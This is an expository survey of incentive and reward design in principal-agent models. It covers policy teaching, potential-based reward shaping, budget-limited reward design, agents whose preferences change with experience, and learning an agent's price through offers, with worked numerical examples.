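Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied a principal who has a target policy for an agent, such as a teacher who wants a student to form particular study habits. They called this problem policy teaching. The principal pays the agent for being in certain states, not for its actions.

Write R(s) for the agent's own reward in state s, Δ(s) for the payment there and π(s) for the target action. An agent that follows the target policy has the value

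W(s) = R(s) + Δ(s) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · W(s′)

The target policy is best for the agent if, in every state s and for every other action a,

Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · W(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · W(s′)

These conditions check one departure from the policy at a time. That is enough, because an agent that cannot gain from any single departure cannot gain from a series of them. The expected cost of the payments follows the same pattern as the agent's value:

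C(s) = Δ(s) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · C(s′)

Once the target policy is fixed, W and C both depend linearly on the payments, so a linear program can find the payments that minimise the cost from the starting state. Zhang and Parkes allow no negative payments, cap the expected total, and add a small margin, ε, to the conditions so that the agent strictly prefers the target.

Payments for states are less precise than payments for actions. If both paths from the fork led to the same place, a reward for arriving there would not make the agent turn right. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. No payments for states can make the agent strictly prefer to stay whichever state it is in, because it would have to find each state better than the other. A payment for the action of staying could.

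### Learning hidden rewards from behaviour

The principal usually does not know R(s) but can learn about it from the agent's responses. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) simulates a child who walks to the park after school and stays there. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park.

Suppose the parents offer a treat at home, and the child now goes to the park first and then home. The parents learn that the treat is enough to get the child to leave the park, but not enough to make the child skip it. Each fact gives an inequality that the child's hidden rewards must satisfy, so the parents can rule out any rewards that violate it.

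Policy teaching repeats this step. The principal guesses a set of rewards consistent with everything it has seen, then offers payments that would lead the agent to follow the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent follows the target policy, the principal can stop, even if the guess was wrong. If the agent does something else, the new inequalities rule out the guess and a region around it.

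A principal who always guesses the centre of gravity of the remaining possibilities eliminates at least 1/e of them, or about 37 per cent by volume, with each failed offer. For n states and rewards no larger than R_max, the number of offers is at most

n · log(R_max / δ) / log(1.58), where δ = ε(1 − γ) / 2γ

With 100 states, rewards of at most 1, a γ of 0.7 and a margin of 0.01, this allows about 1,340 offers. The number may be much smaller in practice. Zhang and Parkes used a quicker method of choosing guesses and needed about 10 offers on average in a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states.

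Their agent plans ahead through the states but treats each set of payments as permanent, so it does not consider that refusing today's offer might bring a better one tomorrow. Zhang and Parkes state that a simple rule can still teach an agent that does consider this, if the agent is patient enough and the principal can afford the target. They also assume that the agent's own rewards stay the same.

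The parents could also change behaviour without paying, for example by having the park gate locked. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) sets out a framework that covers any limited change to the agent's surroundings, such as moving the buttons on a website or putting obstacles in a robot's way. The principal can still learn from the agent's responses if it knows what each change does to the environment. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) instead relaxes the goal, so that the principal accepts any policy in a given set.

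### Rewards that do not redirect the agent

Computer scientists also add rewards to an MDP to help a program learn its task faster, which they call reward shaping. In this case, they want the best policy to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards are safe to add. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

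F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects a bonus when it enters a state with a high potential and gives the bonus back when it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards this way never changes the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it in some MDP.

Suppose γ is 1, the state on the right of the fork has a potential of 2, and every other state has a potential of 0. The agent receives 2 for turning right and loses 2 in the next round. The right path is still worth 3 in total, so a farsighted agent goes left as before. To redirect it, the principal has to let it keep the money. A myopic agent would turn right for a payment of 4 even if it had to return the money a round later, but limited liability prevents the principal from taking the money back.

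Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of other kinds. One program learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its goal, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. A principal who pays an agent each time it arrives in a good state risks the same result, since the agent may leave that state just to return and be paid again.

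### A limited budget

A limit on spending makes it much harder to choose the best policy. Suppose the agent makes three separate choices, and the principal can change any of them:

| Choice | Price | Gain to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 11 |

With enough money, the principal would pay for all three changes. With a budget of 11, it can pay for the second and third, which together cost exactly 11 and gain 20. If it instead started with the changes that gain the most per unit spent, it would choose the first and third and gain only 17. Choosing which changes to pay for is the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The problem is easy with three items, but no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

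Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best policy within a budget is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, and therefore NP-hard, even if the principal knows the agent's rewards. Their exact method took about 20 seconds for the child's walk home with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states. When the parents did not know the child's rewards, the best version of the method needed fewer than seven offers on average to find the best policy within the budget and confirm that it was the best.

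Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, 2024) found two kinds of MDP for which an efficient algorithm comes close to the best answer. Their budget covers every bonus the principal offers, whether or not the agent collects it. If chance sends the agent to one of ten states, and the price of the target action is 1 in each, the principal needs a budget of 10 even though it will pay only 1. They note that their methods also work if the budget limits only what the principal actually pays.

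The first kind has no chance events, so each policy produces a single path. With a budget of B, the principal can afford any path that gives the agent a total at most B below its default. In one of the paper's examples, the default path gives the agent 8 and the principal 2. A second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. A budget of 1 is enough to buy the second path, and a budget of 2 is enough to buy the third.

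The difficulty is the number of paths. With ten actions in each of five rounds, there are 100,000. The algorithm for this case, DFAR, avoids checking them one by one:

1. Round all rewards to multiples of a small number, ε.
2. Working backwards from the last round, list for each state the pairs of totals that the agent and the principal could earn from there.
3. Delete any pair that is no better than another for either party, since it would cost the principal at least as much and bring in no more.
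4. At the starting state, discard the pairs that leave the agent more than B below its default total. Of the rest, choose the one that is best for the principal.
5. Trace the path that produces this pair, and offer V(s) − Q(s, a) for each action along it.

If each party earns between 0 and 1 per round, then with five rounds and an ε of 0.01, rounding leaves at most 501 pairs per state. When the rewards are already multiples of ε, DFAR finds the exact optimum. Otherwise, over H rounds, it needs an extra Hε of budget to come within Hε of the best result possible with B. In this example, Hε is 0.05.

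The second kind of MDP is a tree, in which chance can affect where the agent goes but only one route leads to each state. The principal has to divide its budget, B, among branches before it knows which one the agent will reach. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the cheapest payments leave the agent's value in every state unchanged, so paying for an action in one state does not change the price of actions in other states. Their algorithm therefore prices each action separately and then divides the budget. With slightly more than B, it does at least as well as the best possible use of B.

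In these models, the principal gains nothing from unspent money, so it would pay 2 for a change worth only 0.1 to it if the budget allowed. A principal who can keep the money should also compare each payment with the value of the change it buys. In the example with three paths, this principal earns 2 by paying nothing, 2.5 by buying the second path and 3 by buying the third.

### Agents of unknown type

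Another difficulty is that the principal may know that the agent is one of several types, but not which one. Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, consider a retailer who wants a customer to buy a series of products, whatever the customer's type. The customer is myopic. The retailer has no budget limit but wants to minimise the worst-case total cost.

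Suppose the customer must take two steps. One type needs a payment of 1 for the first step and 5 for the second, while the other needs 5 and then 1. A customer who refuses an offer stays in the same state, and the retailer can make another. If the retailer has to fix one offer for each step in advance, it must offer 5 both times, at a total cost of 10. If it can adapt, it should start by offering 1 for the first step. A customer who accepts is the first type and needs 5 for the second step. A customer who refuses is the second type and needs 5 for the first step and 1 for the second. The retailer pays a total of 6 in either case.

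Every offer can therefore change the agent's behaviour and reveal its type, and the best next offer may depend on everything that has happened so far. Savas and colleagues proved that finding the best adaptive offers is PSPACE-hard, which is stronger evidence than NP-hardness that no efficient algorithm exists. If the principal has to fix its offers in advance, the problem is easier but still NP-complete. It is no easier when the agent plans over several rounds.

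The problem becomes easy if one type of agent always demands at least as much as any other. That type is then the worst case, so a linear program can set the payments as if the principal were certain to face it. This approach minimises the principal's worst possible cost but overpays every other type, so the principal might do better on average by testing lower offers.

### When the principal sees only the next state

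When the principal cannot see the agent's actions, the problem from the one-round project arises in each state of an MDP. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a farsighted agent that knows its environment and a principal whose payments can depend only on the current state and the next one. In the one-round project, hidden effort left the agent with 2 more than its effort cost. A farsighted agent that expects such a surplus in a later state will do unpaid work, at an effort cost of up to 2, to reach that state. It will also pass up a good action now if another is more likely to lead there.

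Wu and colleagues compute the contracts by working backwards from the last round. For each state and action, they find the cheapest payments that induce the action, given what the agent expects to earn in each possible next state. They then choose the action that leaves the principal with the most, record what both parties will earn, and move back one round. The calculation takes polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

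Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* that this method chooses the best contract separately in each state, so the principal cannot use threats. They give an example in which threats are valuable. A first task costs the agent 0.25 and is worth 1 to the principal. A second task follows whether or not the agent does the first. Full effort on the second task costs 0.5 and always produces a result worth 2. Half-hearted effort costs 0.125 and produces that result half the time.

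To get full effort on the second task, the principal must offer a bonus b such that b − 0.5 is at least 0.5b − 0.125. The smallest such bonus is 0.75, which leaves the agent with a surplus of 0.25. If the bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent did the first task, the principal must also pay 0.25 for that task, and earns 0.75 + 1.25 = 2 in total. The principal can instead pay nothing for the first task and offer the bonus only to an agent that has done it. The surplus of 0.25 from the second task then covers the agent's cost of doing the first, and the principal earns 1 + 1.25 = 2.25.

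The three-round contract described earlier saved money in the same way. The contract here also depends on commitment, because the principal would lose 1.25 by withholding the bonus from an agent that skipped the first task. When the principal can see actions and pay for them directly, such a threat does not help it, because the cheapest payments already leave the agent with no more than its default value.

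Contracts that ignore history are also harder to optimise. Bollini and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best one is NP-hard. When several routes lead to the same state, the same bonus has to apply to all of them. A high bonus motivates the agent to take those routes, but costs more than necessary when the agent arrives by chance. Choosing which states should have high bonuses is as hard as finding the smallest set of junctions that touches every road in a network.

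*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient method of computing a nearly optimal policy that can depend on the full history, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Like DFAR, the method works backwards with pairs of payoffs, one for each party. It requires both sides to learn after each round exactly what happened in it. Without that information the problem is PSPACE-hard, even if the principal observes everything and only the agent does not.

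In Bollini and colleagues' model, the principal never learns what the agent did. They replace the history with the promised utility that Spear and Srivastava used in 1987, so that each contract depends only on the round, the state and the current promise. Their algorithm works backwards, finding the best contract for each promise on a grid. Because it rounds the promises, the agent might still gain up to a small amount, ε, by disobeying. To correct this, the principal reduces every payment by a fraction √ε and gives the agent the same fraction of the principal's own reward. The agent may still depart from the plan, but has less reason to do so in ways that hurt the principal. Over H rounds, with rewards of at most 1 in each, the correction costs the principal no more than (H + 1)√ε. For three rounds and an ε of 0.0001, that is 0.04.

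## 2011: paying an agent whose preferences change with experience

Someone who has never recycled may find it too much trouble to work out which bin each bottle goes in. The task gets easier with practice, so a small refund per bottle could start a habit that outlasts the refund. Kung (2011) gives this example in an undergraduate thesis, *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*. Policy teaching cannot describe such a case because it assumes the agent's own rewards stay the same.

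Chen, Kung and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, dropped that assumption. Their agent has a current value for each action, and each round goes as follows:

1. The principal offers a payment for one or more actions.
2. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of current value and payment. If there is a tie, it chooses the target.
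3. The principal pays what it offered for the chosen action, and nothing for the others.
4. The value of the chosen action may change. All other values stay as they were.

The agent's preferences can change with experience in any way. The agent might average its experiences, tire of a toy, or give extra weight to options it has rarely tried. It is myopic about payments, and the principal sees what it chooses but not how much it values each action.

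The price of the target therefore depends on how often the agent has chosen each action, which in turn depends on what the principal has paid for.

### A payment as an investment

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the target is worth 2 to the agent and its only rival is worth 3. Either one's value rises to 10 once the agent has tried it. If the principal pays 1 in the first round, the agent chooses the target, which is then worth 10 against the rival's 3, so the agent keeps choosing it without further payment. If the principal waits a round, the agent tries the rival instead, and the payment needed to get the agent to choose the target rises from 1 to 8. A principal who can pay only 2 a round can then never get the agent to choose the target.

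Suppose this principal saves 0.5 each time the agent chooses the target. The payment costs 1 and saves 5 over ten rounds, but a principal using the one-round rule would wrongly reject it, as with the tenant who gets used to a cooler flat. A principal who waited and had to pay 8 would need sixteen rounds to recover the money.

The one-round rule can also approve payments that are a mistake because they stop the agent from finding out that it would not like the rival. Suppose the target is always worth 2 to the agent, the rival is worth 3 but falls to 1 once tried, and the target saves the principal 1.5 a round. Paying 1 to save 1.5 looks worthwhile in every round, and over ten rounds it earns the principal 5. If the principal pays nothing, the agent tries the rival once and chooses the target in the other nine rounds, which earns the principal 13.5.

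To allow for both cases, let s be the saving in the current round, t the price and W the most the principal can expect to gain over the remaining rounds. If the agent would otherwise choose the rival, paying is worthwhile when

s − t + γ · [W(after the target) − W(after the rival)] > 0

The one-round rule includes only s − t. The bracketed term is the payment's effect on the principal's future position, which can be large and positive, as in the first example, or negative, as in the second.

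Kung simulated principals who know how the agent learns but cannot see its experiences. Each choice of the target was worth 0.5 to the principal, and each simulation ran for 12 rounds with 100 random agents. When the target and the rival were equally good on average, a principal who maximised expected gain one round at a time earned 3.53, and one who planned two rounds ahead earned 3.82. When the rival was better by 0.5 on average, they earned 0.90 and 1.31. Planning three rounds ahead added almost nothing. When the rival was better, the principal who took each round separately was still paying about 50 per cent more than the planners after the eighth round.

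An early payment can also influence what many later customers choose. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) considers customers who favour products that earlier customers liked. The chance that the next customer picks a product is proportional to F(x), where x is the product's number of past successes plus a starting bias. If x is 60 for one product and 40 for the other, F(x) = x gives the leader a 60 per cent chance of being picked, which preserves its share. F(x) = x² gives it a 69 per cent chance, so its share tends to grow.

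Zhou and colleagues proved that a seller can lock in a product with payments that become negligible per round if and only if the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is finite. The sum is finite when F(x) = x² but not when F(x) = x. In their scheme, the seller first pays customers to try every product, then pays them to choose the best one until it accounts for half of all successes, and then stops paying. The limit on total payments grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles it. But if F grows faster than any power of x, no scheme can keep both the payments and the losses from bad products small.

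### Paying only for the target

A principal who knows nothing about the agent's values can't calculate any of this. Chen and colleagues considered such a principal who can pay up to B in every round, has no use for unspent money, and wants the agent to choose the target as soon and as often as possible. This principal should offer B for the target in every round and nothing for anything else.

Kung illustrates the scheme with a shopper who buys one box of cereal at a time. These are her values:

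| | Before any purchase | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Loops | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Berry Bites | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Choco Flakes | 2.5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Without a coupon, the shopper buys Berry Bites once, dislikes it, and then always buys Apple Loops. If the maker of Choco Flakes sends her a coupon worth 1 every week, she still buys Berry Bites in the first week and Apple Loops in the next two. By the fourth week, the value of Apple Loops has fallen to 3 and Choco Flakes with the coupon is worth 3.5, so she switches permanently. Without the coupon, she would have bought Apple Loops again that week and its value would have risen to 10. The coupon needed to make her switch would then have risen from 0.5 to 7.5.

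It might seem that the firm could speed this up by paying her to try the rival cereals, so that they disappoint her sooner. The proof that it cannot has four steps:

1. Add B to the value of the target. This gives a threshold, which is 3.5 here. The agent can't choose the target until every rival is worth 3.5 or less.
2. Count how many times the agent must choose each rival before its value first falls to the threshold. Berry Bites needs one purchase and Apple Loops needs two. A rival's value changes only when the agent chooses it, so every scheme has to wait for these three purchases.
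3. If the principal pays only for the target, the agent makes no unnecessary choices of rivals during the wait. Once a rival has fallen to the threshold, the agent would prefer any rival still above it.
4. After exactly three purchases, then, every rival is at or below the threshold, and in the next round the payment is enough to get the target chosen. No other scheme can be faster.

Chen and colleagues call the third step the threshold lemma. Paying for a rival can change the order in which the agent tries things, but it can't reduce the number of trials. It can also do harm, because a subsidised third box of Apple Loops would put Choco Flakes out of reach.

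The proof for repeated choices uses a lower threshold. Suppose the firm wants m purchases of Choco Flakes as soon as possible. The hardest purchase to get is the one made when the shopper values Choco Flakes least, so the threshold is that lowest value plus B. Under any scheme, the firm has to wait until the shopper's values for the rival cereals fall that far. A firm that pays only for its own cereal waits only for the rival purchases needed for this to happen, so it gets its m purchases in the fewest possible weeks. This holds for every m, so the firm also gets the most purchases in any fixed number of weeks. Even a firm that knew all the shopper's present and future values could not do better.

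The result counts purchases but ignores the cost of the incentives. The maker of Choco Flakes gives away 1 every week, although a single coupon for 0.5 in the fourth week would have been enough. In the example where the target rises from 2 to 10, a principal with a limit of 2 a round would pay 20 over ten rounds, when one payment of 1 would have had the same effect. If the target saved the principal 1.5 a round, it would lose 5 overall by paying every round, instead of gaining 14 by paying once.

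An uninformed principal also cannot safely test whether it still needs to pay. If the agent has not come to prefer the target, a single unpaid round lets it try the rival, and paying the agent to switch back may then be too expensive.

### One budget for every round

Now suppose the budget B must cover all the rounds. To get the agent to choose the target once, the principal should still offer the whole budget for it in every round, because the principal pays nothing until the agent accepts.

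Getting the agent to choose the target repeatedly is much harder, because the principal must decide when to spend. Suppose the budget is 1 and the target is always worth 1 to the agent. If the rival is worth 2 and rises to 10 once tried, the principal should offer its whole budget immediately, and it will get one choice of the target. If the rival is always worth 1.01, the principal should offer 0.01 at a time, and it will get 100 choices. A principal that cannot see the agent's values doesn't know which case it is in.

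Chen and colleagues judged a method by its competitive ratio. This is the worst-case ratio between how often a fully informed principal could get the agent to choose the target and how often the method does so on average. They proved that no method has a bounded ratio here, even if it makes random offers and can see all the current values.

In their proof, the target is always worth 0 and the budget is 1. The rival's value starts at 1 and falls by some large factor, say 100, each time the agent chooses it. At an unknown point it jumps to 2, and the principal can never afford to beat it. The principal always knows the current price but not whether the next one will be 100 times lower or beyond its budget.

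No method can guarantee a tenth of the best possible number of choices if the price may fall 100 times before the rival jumps. To guarantee a tenth, a method would have to spend at least 1 per cent of its budget, on average, at every price. If it spent less at some price, the rival might jump straight afterwards. A fully informed principal would have spent its whole budget at that last, lowest price, and the method would have at most about 3 per cent as many choices. But 100 falls make 101 prices, and spending 1 per cent at each would take more than the whole budget. The same argument with steeper falls rules out weaker guarantees.

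Real prices cannot keep falling like this, because there is a smallest coin. With a budget of £100, a price that starts at £100 reaches a penny after two such falls, so the argument gives a much weaker limit in practice. It still shows that a principal with one budget needs some idea of how the agent's values will change, while a principal with a renewing budget does not.

### What knowledge is worth

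A principal who knows every present and future value can find the best plan in polynomial time. To check whether it can get m choices of the target in R rounds, it works out what the agent would choose over R − m rounds without the target, and notes the lowest value that the best rival reaches. It pays nothing until that point, and then just enough to bring the target up to that value. By the threshold lemma, no plan that leaves time for m choices can bring the best rival's value any lower. The principal repeats the check for different values of m, halving the range each time, so 1,000 rounds take about ten checks.

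Take the cereals again, but suppose that Choco Flakes is always worth 2.5 and the firm has 3 to spend over ten weeks.

| Rival boxes bought so far | Value of the best rival | Price of Choco Flakes | Purchases that 3 will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |

The firm should wait three weeks and then pay 0.5 a week for six weeks. If it started a week earlier or later, it could not afford any purchase.

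Most principals know something about the agent but not everything. Chen and colleagues solved a small case of this, which Kung describes as a new restaurant competing with an established one. A customer values the established restaurant at 1. Their first impression of the new one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is their experience of the next meal there. They value the new restaurant at the average of their experiences so far. The new restaurant has coupons worth 1 in total to offer over the customer's next two outings, and it can see whether the customer comes but not what they thought of the food.

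Let α be the first coupon. The customer uses it if their first impression is at least 1 − α, which has probability α. If they stay away, the restaurant still has its whole budget and can be sure of a visit next time. So it gets at least one visit whatever happens, and should maximise the chance of two. After a first visit it offers the remaining 1 − α, and the customer returns if their average experience is at least α. For α between 1/3 and 1/2, this gives

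chance of two visits = α − (3α − 1)²/2

The first term is the chance of a first visit, and the second subtracts the cases in which the customer comes once and is too disappointed to return. The formula has its largest value, 7/18, when α is 4/9. The expected number of visits is then 1 + 7/18 = 25/18, or about 1.39.

An even split of the budget gives 1.375. Reducing the first coupon from 1/2 to 4/9 makes a first visit slightly less likely, but it raises from 3/4 to 7/8 the chance that a customer who comes will return, because these customers had better first impressions and the restaurant has more left to offer them. In simulations with three outings, the best first coupon is about 0.37, and the best second coupon is 0.27 if the customer came and 0.54 if they did not. These results assume the customer is myopic, because with two outings, staying away raises the second coupon from 5/9 to 1.

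*The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (Solan, Tabbach and Zhao, 2025) also divides one budget between two rounds, but its agent looks ahead, and the agent's preferences change by chance instead of through experience. In each round, the agent's cost of doing the task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The principal should spend most of a small budget on the first time the agent does the task, whichever round that is, because the agent is unlikely to have a low cost in both rounds, but should keep most of a large budget for the second time.

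The relation between the two costs also matters. Suppose the budget is 1 and the principal pays the agent all of it for doing the task twice. If the cost is the same in both rounds, the agent does the task twice only when that cost is 1/2 or less, which is half the time. If the two costs always add up to 1, so that a high cost follows a low one, the agent always does the task twice.

### Random choices and inflated ratings

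The advice to pay only for the target can fail if the agent sometimes acts at random. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with a renewing budget of 2 a round. The target is always worth 1 to the agent. One rival starts at 5, falls to 0 after the agent tries it once, and returns to 5 for good after a second try. The other starts at 4 and falls to 0 for good after one try. The principal can get the agent to choose the target only while both rivals are at 0.

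If the principal pays only for the target, the agent tries the first rival, then the second, then the target. In either of the two rounds after it tries the first rival, choosing that rival again at random would send it back to 5 permanently. The principal does better to pay for the second rival in the first round, so that the agent tries the unstable first rival after the second and only one round is risky. If the agent picks one of the three actions at random 3 per cent of the time, this reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to about 1 per cent.

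Chen and colleagues also assume that payments never change what the agent thinks of an action. A coupon may get the shopper to try Choco Flakes, but her opinion of the cereal then depends only on the cereal itself. In *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) relax this assumption for a stream of customers who choose products by their average ratings. Customers who receive a discount give higher ratings, and the principal cannot tell how much of a rating comes from the discount. A bad product could therefore look like the best one and stay popular after the discounts stop.

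Liu and colleagues found that the principal can prevent this with standard bandit algorithms. One of them adds an allowance for uncertainty to each product's average rating, recommends the product with the highest total, and pays the customer the difference in average rating between the current favourite and the recommended product. The payment can't exceed the recommended product's allowance, which is √(2 log t / n) at round t if the product has n ratings. As ratings accumulate, both the payments and their effect on the average rating shrink. The principal's regret and total payments grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If each unit of payment raises a rating by at most one unit, the upper bound on how often customers choose a bad product is roughly four times the bound for honest ratings.

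*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extended this to infinitely many products, provided that similar products have similar rewards. If the products vary along a single dimension, the limits on regret and payments grow roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so halving the average loss takes about eight times as many rounds. Both papers assume that a payment can only raise ratings, so neither covers people who lose interest in an activity after being paid to do it.

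## 2012: finding an agent's price by making offers

If a principal has no other use for its budget, it makes sense to offer all of it for the target in every round. A principal that can keep what it doesn't spend would rather find out how little the agent will accept, but it has to risk a refusal to do so. Reddi and Brunskill worked out when that risk is worth taking, in a model they call an Incentive Decision Process.

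The agent has a default action and one or more alternatives. Each action has a fixed cost to the principal, and the default costs the most. The principal knows these costs, although *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) considers one that has to learn its own payoffs too. Each alternative also has a price, which stays the same in every round and which only the agent knows. The principal starts with a probability for each possible combination of prices. A round then has three steps:

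1. The principal chooses one alternative and offers one of K possible payments for it.
2. The agent, which is myopic, accepts if the payment covers the price of that alternative. Otherwise it takes the default action.
3. After an acceptance, the principal bears the cost of the alternative and makes the payment. After a refusal, it bears the cost of the default and pays nothing.

The principal wants the lowest expected total cost over H rounds. If it asks the agent for its prices, the agent might exaggerate them. Reddi and Brunskill add that some people don't know their own preferences or are in denial about them, as with diet and exercise, and that a baby learning a new behaviour cannot answer at all.

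### What a trial offer is worth

Suppose the default costs the principal 10 a round and the only alternative costs the principal nothing. The agent's price is 2 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 3/4. If the principal offers 6 in every round, the agent always accepts, and the principal pays 6H over H rounds.

The principal could instead offer 2 in the first round. If the agent accepts, the principal keeps offering 2 and spends 2H in total. If the agent refuses, the first round costs 10 and each later round costs 6, which makes 6H + 4. The expected cost is

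1/4 · 2H + 3/4 · (6H + 4) = 5H + 3

This is less than 6H only if there are more than three rounds. The trial raises the expected cost from 12 to 13 over two rounds, but lowers it from 72 to 63 over twelve.

More generally, let p be the probability that the agent accepts the low offer, d the difference between the low payment and the safe one, and L the extra cost of a refused round compared with a round at the safe payment. The trial is worthwhile when

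p · d · H > (1 − p) · L

In the example, d and L are both 4. If the default cost were 30 instead of 10, L would be 24, and the trial would be worthwhile only with more than 18 rounds left. A principal with more to gain from the change should therefore be less willing to haggle over its price. If the relationship has no fixed end and the principal discounts later rounds, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, so the original trial is worthwhile when γ is more than 2/3.

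### A range of possible prices

With only two possible prices, one offer is enough to find the agent's price. With more, the principal has to plan a series of offers, and the best next offer depends on the answers so far. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the chooser cannot see the current state, here the agent's price. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), which studies a seller's version of the problem, notes that finding the best plan for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general. This is partly because the chooser has to plan for every belief it might hold, and there can be infinitely many.

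Reddi and Brunskill proved that the problem is much easier when there is only one alternative. Either answer to an offer rules out prices at one end of the range and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The principal therefore has to remember only the lowest and highest prices still possible. With K payment levels there are K(K + 1)/2 such ranges, or 5,050 for 100 levels, and each range is a state in an ordinary MDP.

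These inferences depend on honest answers. In one case in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025), a buyer accepts an offer only if the item is worth at least 18 more than the price, because accepting would lead to later prices of 10 instead of 1.

To compute the best offers, let C be the cost of the default, c the cost of the alternative and δ(k) the k-th payment level. Let V(h, i, j) be the lowest expected cost of h more rounds when the price lies between δ(i) and δ(j). An offer of δ(k) that the agent might refuse has the expected cost

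P(accept) · [c + δ(k) + V(h − 1, i, k)] + P(refuse) · [C + V(h − 1, k + 1, j)]

The agent is certain to accept δ(j), so the principal can also offer that payment in every remaining round, at a cost of h · (c + δ(j)). V(h, i, j) is the smallest of these costs. The calculation starts with ranges that contain a single price, where there is nothing left to learn, and builds up to the full range.

Suppose the default again costs 10 and the alternative nothing, but the price is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. These are the costs over ten rounds if the principal chooses its later offers well:

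| First offer | Cost if the price is 2 | Cost if it is 4 | Cost if it is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, repeated in every round | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 46 | 68 | 44.7 |

The best first offer is 4. If the agent accepts, the principal tries 2 in the next round. If the agent refuses, its price must be 6. A principal that knew the price would spend 40 on average, so not knowing it costs this principal 4 over the ten rounds. With only three rounds, the principal should still start with 4, but if the agent accepts, it should keep paying 4, because the two remaining rounds are too few to justify trying a lower offer.

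In both examples the principal tests first and then settles on one payment. Reddi and Brunskill proved that at least one best plan always has this form. The principal learns nothing from a round at the safe payment, so it can move such rounds to the end and have longer to use what it learns from the trials.

### Several alternatives

A thermostat has several cooler settings, and Reddi and Brunskill assume that the ones that cost the principal least are the ones the agent likes least. The principal can then learn about several prices from one answer. If a tenant accepts 4 for 18 degrees, 4 would also be enough for 19, and if the tenant refuses, 4 would not be enough for 17.

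The principal now has to track a range for every alternative, and with N alternatives the number of states can grow as K^(2N). Five alternatives and ten payment levels could produce 10 billion states. Reddi and Brunskill therefore propose an approximation, the SEQ-MDP, in which the principal considers one alternative at a time, starting with the one that costs it least. It has to find that alternative's exact price before making offers for the next one, but it can stop searching at any point and keep paying for the best alternative it has found. The number of states then grows only as N²K³, or about 25,000 in the same example. The principal still has to update its probabilities after each answer, and this computation grows as K^N unless the prices are related in some simple way.

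The best sequential plan costs more than the best unrestricted plan by at most

N · (C − c(1)) + [δ(1) − δ(1)] + [δ(2) − δ(1)] + … + [δ(K) − δ(1)]

where c(1) is the cost of the cheapest alternative. The proof describes a simple search that never exceeds this limit:

1. Offer the largest payment for the cheapest alternative, and lower it one level at a time until the agent refuses. The last payment it accepted is the price.
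2. Move to the next alternative. The agent likes this one better, so it would certainly accept the same payment. Start one level lower, and again go down until the agent refuses.
3. Continue in this way through the other alternatives.

Each refusal finishes the search for one alternative, so there are at most N refusals, and each costs at most C − c(1) more than the best plan would. Each acceptance rules out one payment level, so the principal overpays at most once at each level. The limit on the total loss doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the average loss per round becomes negligible in a long relationship.

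### Greedy and cautious searches

Reddi and Brunskill compared their methods with two simpler rules. The greedy rule makes the offer with the lowest expected cost in the current round. The other, which they call diagnose-and-act, first finds the exact price of every alternative by a kind of binary search, then pays for the best one in every remaining round.

In the two-price example, the greedy principal never tries 2, because that offer has an expected cost of 8 in the current round, while the safe offer costs 6. Over twelve rounds it spends 72 when it could have spent 63. The principal that diagnoses first always tries 2, even when there is only one round and the information is useless.

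In the main simulation, the default cost the principal 2 a round and the three alternatives cost 1/3, 2/3 and 1. There were five payment levels, from 0.2 to 1. For each run, Reddi and Brunskill drew the agent's prices at random from the combinations that fit its order of preference. They simulated relationships of up to 20 rounds, averaged the total cost over 1,000 runs, and repeated this ten times to measure how much the average varied.

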